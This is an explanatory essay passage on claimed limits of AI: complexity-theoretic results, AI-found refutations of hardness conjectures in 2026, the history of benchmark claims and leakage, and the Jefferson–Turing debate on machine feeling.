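A further result uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can correctly certify AGI for every system, and that a system cannot always certify itself. It may still be possible to prove that a particular system meets a particular standard, just as it is possible to prove that a particular sorting program works. The result also doesn't rule out the existence of such a system.

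### What a designer can change

A limit proved for one design also applies to a new design that keeps the feature the proof depends on. For transformers, Merrill and Sabharwal identified this feature as parallelism. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at the same time, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. They suggested that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits.

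Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal later tested this idea on a rival design, the state-space model, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). A state-space model appears to read text one token at a time and update a memory as it goes, which is what the cup task requires. But its designers had restricted the updates so that a computer could calculate them in parallel during training. The researchers proved that the leading versions are also confined to TC⁰, so an engineer who switched to one of them to track the ball would still face the same limit.

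Other designs, such as looped transformers, give up some parallelism. A looped transformer passes its internal lists of numbers through the same layers repeatedly, without writing words in between. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that, with about log n repetitions, looped transformers can do more than a transformer that writes about log n intermediate steps. Designers could therefore learn from the theorem about fixed layers what to change and what they would give up by changing it.

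The proofs by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli and by van Rooij and colleagues assume almost nothing about how the system works. They therefore also cover later designs, but they don't identify any part of the machine for an engineer to improve. An engineer can instead change the task, the kind of data or the error allowed, for example by letting a model decline to answer. The builders of termination provers did the same when they let their tools answer "unknown".

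## Can an unproved conjecture support a permanent limit?

Computer scientists can seldom prove that a useful task has no fast procedure. More often they prove that a fast procedure for it would also give a fast procedure for another task that people have tried for decades to speed up. Such a limit is only as secure as the assumption that the other task has no fast procedure, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted several of the hardness assumptions that researchers had relied on most.

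### How a reduction transfers a limit

A reduction translates one task into another. A standard example starts from 3SUM, the task of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number a, searches for two others that add up to −a. Each search starts with the smallest and largest numbers in the list. If their sum is too small, the method replaces the smaller number with the next one up, and if the sum is too large, it replaces the larger number with the next one down. Each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

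One can translate 3SUM into the problem of deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a straight line by turning each number a into the point (a, a³). The slope from a's point to b's is a² + ab + b², and the slope from a's point to c's is a² + ac + c². For three different numbers, these slopes are equal exactly when a + b + c = 0. For example, −5, 2 and 3 add up to zero, and the points (−5, −125), (2, 8) and (3, 27) lie on a line with slope 19.

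Anyone with a fast method for the point problem therefore also has one for 3SUM. If 3SUM needs about n² steps, so does the point problem. The translation doesn't work in reverse, because most sets of points do not lie on the curve y = x³.

### The conjectures and the evidence for them

The 3SUM conjecture was that no method solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A similar conjecture concerned all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the task of finding the shortest distance between every two places in a network of n places. The textbook method takes each place in turn and checks whether going through it shortens the route between each pair. That takes about n³ steps, and the conjecture was that no method solves APSP in n^(3−ε) steps.

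Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, in which the task is to determine whether any setting of n switches satisfies every rule in a list, with rules such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". There are 2ⁿ possible settings. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a method from 1985 whose time grows like 1.618ⁿ. For 100 switches that is about 8 × 10²⁰, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every setting. Later methods lowered the base further, but ETH implied that nobody could bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The strong form, SETH, added that the best possible base approaches 2 as the rules are allowed to mention more switches, so exhaustive search is nearly the best method.

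In about 2024 Bill Gasarch wrote a note on why people believed these conjectures, which he published unchanged in November 2026 as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He gave two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. Many people had failed to find a fast method for satisfiability, and Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin had proved that such a method would give a fast method for every task whose solutions are quick to check. For 3SUM, APSP and ETH he had only the failed attempts and his own opinion, and he lamented that 3SUM has no theorem like Cook and Levin's.

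There was some other evidence for the conjecture. Gasarch counted 15 to 20 tasks that are equivalent to 3SUM, so people who worked on any of them had in effect worked on 3SUM too. Researchers had also proved that 3SUM needs about n² tests if each test may involve only three of the numbers. But about n(log n)² tests are enough if each may involve six, so the n² bound depends on the three-number limit.

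In *Matching triangles and basing hardness on an extremely popular conjecture* (2015), Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu called the evidence for the 3SUM, APSP and SETH conjectures "circumstantial" and proposed a safer premise, that at least one of the three is true. They found this much more believable, because it could be false only if researchers in geometry, graph algorithms and satisfiability had all missed a breakthrough in their own field. They then derived limits for other tasks from this premise alone. For example, if the premise holds, it takes about n³ steps to check whether every three colours appear together in some triangle of a network with n coloured nodes.

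Confidence in the n² bound lasted until shortly before the end. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, February 2026) still described it as a "long-standing barrier". Virginia Vassilevska Williams co-wrote the paper.

### October 2026

Eight months later she helped to disprove it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), which gave methods that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two long, thin matrices. It follows a multiplication method from 1982 but skips every step not needed to compute those entries.

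Researchers had already reduced both 3SUM and APSP to essentially this task to show that it was hard. When the task turned out to be easier than they had thought, the same reductions yielded faster methods for both problems.

The gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n² is 10¹⁸ and n^1.9992 is about 9.84 × 10¹⁷, a saving of 1.6 per cent. Halving the work would require a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. These figures also leave out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous, so nobody will use the method in its present form. But reducing the exponent by 0.0008 still refutes the conjecture, which was that no fixed saving in the exponent is possible.

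Two new algorithms refuted ETH later that month. OpenAI announced a faster method for 3-SAT on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm that a research version of Claude had found on 16 October without human input. Both methods have a running time of 2 to a power proportional to n log log n/√(log n). This power grows more slowly than n, so the base of the exponential falls towards 1, though very slowly. If the constant of proportionality were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the base would be about 1.58 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches and 1.10 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both methods also work when each rule mentions any fixed number of switches, so they refute SETH too.

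These methods are even further from practical use than the one for 3SUM. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) found that no algorithm of Anthropic's type would beat older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Both numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

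The 2015 premise had therefore failed within a month. The three conjectures' chances of being false were not independent. If they had been, and each had been one in ten, all three would have been false only one time in a thousand. Abboud and colleagues had noted that a fast way to find a triangle of total weight zero would refute both the 3SUM and the APSP conjecture. A different algorithm refuted SETH, but AI found that one as well. Anything that makes researchers in every field better at finding algorithms threatens all such conjectures.

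### Losing a limit without gaining a method

Tasks equivalent to APSP, such as finding the lowest-weight set of edits that turns one data tree into another, immediately gained faster methods. Other tasks lost only the reason for thinking them hard. Nobody has found a method that takes n^(2−ε) steps to tell whether three of n points lie on a line. The reduction from 3SUM can't supply one, because it turns a fast method for the three-point problem into a fast method for 3SUM, not the reverse. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the affected chains of reductions as intact "but with no valid source of hardness".

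The same thing happened to tasks that had depended on ETH. A vertex cover is a set of places in a network that touches every link. The new methods for 3-SAT also speed up the search for the smallest vertex cover, but the speed-up does not follow if the chosen places must also be connected to one another. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the natural way to write this requirement as a formula uses about n log n switches, and the new methods are not fast enough to make up for the extra switches.

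Many limits can also be based on a weaker premise. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a hypothesis from 1990, which implies that no method solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The October methods are consistent with this, because their exponent, n log log n/√(log n), eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other fixed power of n below 1. Under ETH, finding the shortest tour through n points in a plane required about 2 to the power √n steps. Under the older hypothesis, the exponent √n becomes n^(0.5−ε), which gives a nearly as strong limit. The paper also discusses what to assume if this hypothesis also fails. Gasarch suggested conjecturing that 3SUM has no method faster than n^1.5, "at least until AI gives" one with an exponent of 1.499999.

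### Orthogonal vectors and attention

The limits on attention, the operation that compares every pair of tokens in a transformer, now depend on the orthogonal vectors conjecture. It concerns a problem about two lists, each containing n strings of 0s and 1s. The problem is to decide whether there is a pair of strings, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same place, such as 100 and 011. The conjecture is that, for any fixed ε > 0, no method can always solve this problem in n^(2−ε) steps, even when the strings are only a constant multiple of log n digits long.

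SETH used to support this conjecture through a simple reduction:

1. Split the switches of a satisfiability problem into two halves, and list all 2^(n/2) settings of each half.
2. For each setting, write a string with one digit for each rule, 0 if the setting already satisfies the rule and 1 if it does not.
3. A setting of one half and a setting of the other together satisfy every rule exactly when their strings never have a 1 in the same place.

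A fast method for orthogonal vectors would therefore beat exhaustive search for satisfiability. But a fast method for satisfiability doesn't give one for orthogonal vectors, because most lists of strings do not come from a problem with few switches. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that the orthogonal vectors conjecture is still open now that SETH has been refuted, and proves a version of it for circuits with a fixed number of layers. The limit proved for those circuits is permanent, but ordinary programs are not restricted to such circuits.

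*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) derives the quadratic limit for attention directly from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, without SETH. The limit applies if the lists of numbers that represent the tokens get longer as the text does, however slowly, and the answer must be accurate to many digits. For lists of a fixed length d, Huang and Chen found a faster method, with an exponent of 4/3 when d is 4 but about 1.97 when d is 128, a common length in language models. Proofs that exact attention needs close to n² steps can still stand because they can rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which nobody has refuted. Some limits on updating attention when a single entry changes have no such replacement premise, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the conjecture behind those limits.

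However, the orthogonal vectors conjecture has less support than it had in September, because the hyperclique hypothesis, which had supported a version of it, was disproved in November. Suppose a record lists which trios among n people have worked together, and the task is to find four people among whom every trio has worked together. Checking every group of four takes about n⁴ steps, and the hypothesis implied that no method could lower the exponent. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives a method that takes n^3.99999 steps. AI models found the method with minimal human input.

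Two theorems had suggested that algebra would not help with this task, each by showing that a certain class of algebraic methods needs n⁴ steps. Methods in the second class fix in advance the order in which they combine their data. Fischer's method breaks the sum into many parts and uses whichever of two orders is faster for each part, so neither theorem applies. Fischer regards hardness hypotheses as markers of the current frontier, useful for showing researchers which obstacle to attack. On that view, the refutations are progress, but a limit that depends on such a hypothesis was never permanent.

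### A conjecture that turned out to be true

The same autumn also brought support for the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002 and many experts had doubted. It concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 after reaching some limit. If all the equations can hold together, the system is easy to solve, because a guess at one unknown determines the others connected to it. If only 99 per cent can hold together, this method can fail, because one wrong equation in a chain spoils every value worked out after it. Khot conjectured that in this case, if the limit is large enough, satisfying even 1 per cent of the equations is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would give a fast method for every task whose solutions are quick to check.

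OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on 6 October. Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and never doubted it, although many of her colleagues did. Gasarch, who had favoured all four conjectures, said he was "1-for-4". Informal expert opinion was therefore a poor guide in both directions that month.

The proof makes many limits on approximation more secure. One such limit applies to the problem of dividing guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A method from 1995 always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implied that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP. Now that the conjecture has been proved, the limit depends only on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

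### P versus NP and secret codes

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The new methods for 3-SAT don't settle it because they take far more than polynomial time. Thousands of conditional limits would become theorems if P ≠ NP were proved, and would no longer hold if P = NP were proved.

Specialists disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that one was not far off. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on 3 December that he also believes P ≠ NP but does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that mathematicians have solved other problems that once looked hopeless. Fortnow also pointed out that the answer might matter less in practice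 than people expect. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while programs work well on the cases people care about.

Cryptography depends directly on conditional limits. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not make codes safe, because it would concern only the hardest cases of a task, whereas a code must be hard to break for almost every key. Designers therefore assume that breaking a particular code takes a particular amount of work. In July 2026 Anthropic lowered the estimate for HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimate for its smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or from nearly 600 years to less than five minutes at a billion steps a second. The attack still takes exponential time and the larger versions are still out of reach, but the smallest version is no longer secure.

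On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought forward their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

### What a long failure is evidence of

The more likely a search was to find a method if one exists, the more strongly its failure suggests that none does. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a fast method exists, and that fifty years of research would have an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it does. After fifty years without success, the probability that it exists falls to about 17 per cent. If the research had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 47 per cent.

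A method that halved the running time on ordinary lists of numbers would presumably have had a high chance of being found, since many people wanted one and tests would have revealed it. Decades of failure were therefore good evidence that 3SUM had no such method, and it still seems to have none. A method that saves 1.6 per cent on a billion numbers, before accounting for enormous constant factors, would have been much easier to miss. The failures were therefore strong evidence only against the useful kind of method, although the conjectures ruled out both.

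Researchers can also come close to a result without knowing it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams tried to skip unneeded steps in matrix multiplication before Claude did, but they started from other algebraic identities and did not succeed. The identity that worked dates from about 1981. ETH stood for 27 years, but a month after it was refuted, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a refutation that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* as elementary, self-contained and 18 pages long.

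Even if every method we know is slow, a faster one may exist. In 2025 a journal published a claimed proof that satisfiability requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument relied on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

As AI gets better at finding methods, its failures will become stronger evidence than human failures have been, but they are not yet very strong evidence. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October did not include P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson put it. But by his account the model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, for roughly three hours each, and solved about a tenth of them. Failure was therefore the usual result, and some of the unsolved problems may be easy for the next model.

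## What happened to tasks once said to be beyond machines?

Machines have done many things that people said were beyond them, though this does not prove that they will eventually do everything else. AI recently exceeded Lance Fortnow's expectations. In a 2022 article that he quotes in Computational Complexity, he wrote that "we sit a long way from" an AI system that could take one of his research papers, fill in the details of its informal proofs and verify them. In November 2026 he admitted that he had "failed to imagine" that AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

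Several other claims of the past fifteen years were also exact enough to check:

| Who and when | Claim | What happened | By what means | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hector Levesque, 2011 | Working out the pronouns in Winograd schemas takes common sense | 90% correct in 2019 | Language models trained on huge amounts of text | Two of the test's three designers called it a poor measure of common sense |
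| François Chollet, 2019 | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles measure an ability to learn new tasks that AI lacked | 87.5% in December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, trained partly on the public practice puzzles | Called the advance "surprising and important", and made harder puzzles |
| Lance Fortnow, 2022 | AI is far from completing and checking a paper's proofs | Done by 2026 | Models that write computer-checked proofs | Admitted a failure of imagination |
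| Subbarao Kambhampati's group, 2024 | Language models cannot plan by themselves | 97% on a disguised planning test by 2026 | Models trained to reason at length | Put the first such model in a new category and set harder problems |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | AI may need decades for some FrontierMath Tier 4 problems | 97.6% in September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Declared the test saturated |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | AI will need many more moves than people in ARC-AGI-3 games | Fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Reported that it had expected otherwise |

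### Pronouns and puzzles

Levesque's test uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. A program that ignores the last word gives the same answer both times, so it can do no better than chance. People usually answer correctly without noticing the ambiguity. In 2011, it seemed that a machine would have to know about sizes, containers and much else to answer correctly.

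At a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no program did much better than chance. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report that language models reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November. They concluded that a system can solve the schemas without common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned of this in a February 2011 email, where he said he expected the challenge to attract engineers with "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow kind of sentence.

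Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed the ARC puzzles to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. At the end of that year o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI can do (quoted in Willison, 2024).

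The next set, ARC-AGI-2, was much harder for machines, and o3 scored under 3 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 contest with 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had reached 95.0 per cent by September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve every game. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra later scored 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Anyone who states a limit for this test therefore has to specify what the machine may remember.

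ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had expected a machine able to solve the games to still need much more exploration than a person. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used about half as many actions per level as the median person.

### Planning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, based their claim on a test called PlanBench. One of its puzzles, Blocksworld, asks for a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the words for the moves with unrelated ones but leaves the puzzle the same. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of 600 disguised ones, which suggested that it was recalling plans rather than working them out. Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a system spending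 the same time on every token cannot be reasoning properly.

Seven months later OpenAI released o1, which uses a long chain of thought. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) described o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and looked for its weaknesses. o1 solved only 23.6 per cent of problems that needed at least 20 moves. When they made problems impossible, it recognised this in 27 per cent of cases and often produced a plan anyway. A conventional planning program solved all 600 original problems, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

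These were fair criticisms of o1, but later models have overcome at least the difficulty with long plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a separate program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. The language models had no outside tools.

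Not every recent model plans this well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3 per cent. The 2024 claim may still hold for the models Kambhampati's group tested. But it was wrong as a claim about all language models that write one token at a time, because reasoning models also write that way.

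"The Illusion of Thinking", a June 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, described a similar weakness. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size the models failed every time, even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving the puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

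Alex Lawsen replied in a paper that listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with fifteen, so a model may run out of space to write them all, even if it can write a short program that prints them. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, have no solution. He later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but his objection to the river-crossing puzzles is correct.

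Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that long answers are less of an obstacle than they were. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, more than the Tower of Hanoi needs with ten discs. But that plan solved a fairly easy puzzle about a lift, so it doesn't show how today's models would do on Apple's puzzles.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, made the FrontierMath problems hard so that they would last. For Tier 4, the hardest set, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks turning some of their own research into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Epoch's website warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

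Fourteen months later Astra solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems (97.6 per cent). It also solved the last problem that had defeated every other model. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to the intended one.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that general machine intelligence is impossible, think scores like these are poor evidence against their view. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that require a model to repair real software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's auditors had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. They also found that models from several companies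 could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the set. If the tests for all of these rejected correct repairs, a perfect programmer would have scored only about 84 per cent. The best models scored near 80 per cent, so flawed tests may have caused many of their remaining failures.

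FrontierMath also had errors in 42 per cent of its problems, and Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 to fix them (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so the scores of 5 and 97.6 per cent come from different versions. But the other 31 problems were unchanged, and Astra missed only one problem in total, so the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

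A more serious worry is that OpenAI's models may have learned some of the answers, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the earlier version, with their solutions. If so, the models should have done better on those 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it did not. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but it gives no sign of leakage. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent on the new version.

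Corrêa and colleagues looked for leakage differently, by replacing every name in their planning problems with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised four of the eight types of puzzle from their structure. If it had relied on remembered solutions, it should have kept more of its score on those four than on the others. Its score fell by seven points in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the rest.

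On some other tests, scores fall much further when the material is new. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a version OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but anyone who had seen only the original scores would have overestimated how well the models could exploit new flaws.

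### Proofs that did not exist before

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, with proofs checked in Lean. Leaked answers cannot explain these proofs, because nobody had solved the problems before. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Someone also has to check that the problem was still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that others had already published. A similar mistake is very unlikely for the lower bound on the permanent polynomial, because specialists had wanted a proof for decades.

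Landgrebe and Smith predicted in October 2026 that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material." The prediction was already false then, because a new proof of an old conjecture is such a sequence. They cite Apple's paper in support, but the Tower of Hanoi appears in countless programming textbooks, so unfamiliar material cannot explain the models' failures there.

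Mathematics has fixed rules, so success there does not refute their main argument, which is about open-ended situations. They acknowledge that faulty benchmarks do not support it either.

### Failures that nobody announces

The successes could all be genuine and still be a poor guide to what will happen next, since people remember these claims partly because machines overturned them. Suppose machines had overturned six claims out of six. A standard rule for estimating a probability adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, which would give the next claim a 7 in 8 chance of being overturned. But the rule assumes a random sample, and these six claims were not chosen at random.

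Developers also choose which tests to work on, and they prefer tests they can score. Chollet wrote in a February 2026 post, quoted on Hacker News, that he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year and that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it. Developers work less on claims that nobody can score, so such a claim may survive even if it is false.

Published proofs have the same problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of its ten problems in August, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not disclose how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve.

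Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems each had $300 per problem to find a proof or disproof in Lean, with no human help. Astra solved two, and the others solved none. In October, First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages. The best system, which used Astra, solved nine. The same model can therefore seem much more or less capable depending on which problems are chosen.

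### Claims that still stand

Some exact predictions still stood in late 2026. Fortnow believes that settling P versus NP requires new techniques that AI will not find on its own. He also predicts that, in practice, no version of the new 3-SAT methods will beat the standard method, which learns a new rule from each dead end. In planning, Corrêa and colleagues report that conventional programs keep a decisive lead when the plan must be the shortest possible. These programs also use far less computing power.

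Neither these claims nor the ones that failed came with a proof that they would last. Most of the failed claims were not about permanence. Fortnow had written of "a long way", Kambhampati's group had described one kind of model, and Chollet had expected AI to beat the games. The record is therefore good evidence that experts underestimate how fast AI will improve, and a reason to doubt predictions based only on what machines cannot do yet. It gives no reason to doubt a theorem such as Turing's, because no machine has overturned one.

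### Moving the goalposts

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the review of the Winograd schemas, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which seem to demand more than human intelligence.

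Critics can reply that a machine may pass a test because the test was poor. This reply is most convincing when someone identified the weakness beforehand, as Hofstadter did eight years before machines mastered the Winograd schemas. ARC Prize also said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that solving it would not prove general intelligence, since its games have fixed rules and goals. The reply is less convincing when a critic finds fault with a test only after a machine has passed it, and then does the same with the next one.

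Some critics count failing a test as evidence about a machine's ability, but not passing it. When o3 did badly on ARC-AGI-2, the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called this "clear evidence" that AI was far below human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not be evidence of such intelligence. These claims are inconsistent, because if failing a test makes an ability less likely, passing it must make the ability at least slightly more likely.

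Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of having some general ability, every system with the ability passes a certain test, and 30 per cent of systems without it also pass. Failing the test then rules the ability out, while passing raises its probability to about 27 per cent. If 90 per cent of systems without the ability could pass, passing would raise the probability only to about 11 per cent. Evidence that systems can easily pass without the ability is therefore a good reason to give a pass little weight. To give it no weight, a critic would have to believe that systems without the ability are as likely to pass as systems with it.

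## Are some limits about something other than performance?

Some critics hold that a machine could talk, reason and write as well as anyone and still understand nothing and feel nothing. No test result would satisfy them, because they don't think that what machines lack is an ability. People made such claims long before any machine could hold a conversation, so these critics are not necessarily changing their standard because machines have improved.

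### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

In his lecture *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson (1949) demanded that a machine write a sonnet from felt emotion and know that it had written it. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse, although it could easily "artificially signal" such feelings. The demand for a felt sonnet only sets a standard. In saying that no mechanism could feel, Jefferson asserted a permanent limit, but he gave no argument for it in the passage that Turing quoted.

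Turing's own standard was a game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing took Jefferson to be denying that such a test shows anything about thinking. On the most extreme version of that view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel yourself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Turing noted that instead of arguing about this with one another, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

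Turing suspected that Jefferson would accept a good enough conversation, as examiners do when they question students aloud to check whether they have merely memorised something. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

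This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but Jefferson could have asked only for a reason to think a machine has feelings. Other people have bodies and brains like ours, which is a reason to think they have feelings like ours, but this reason doesn't apply to a machine made of valves. Turing's reply also addresses how we know whether something feels, not whether it does. He admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before finding out how well a machine could play the game. He declined to define thinking in a 1952 BBC discussion with Jefferson, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He also thought a machine might develop emotions as a by-product of being taught.

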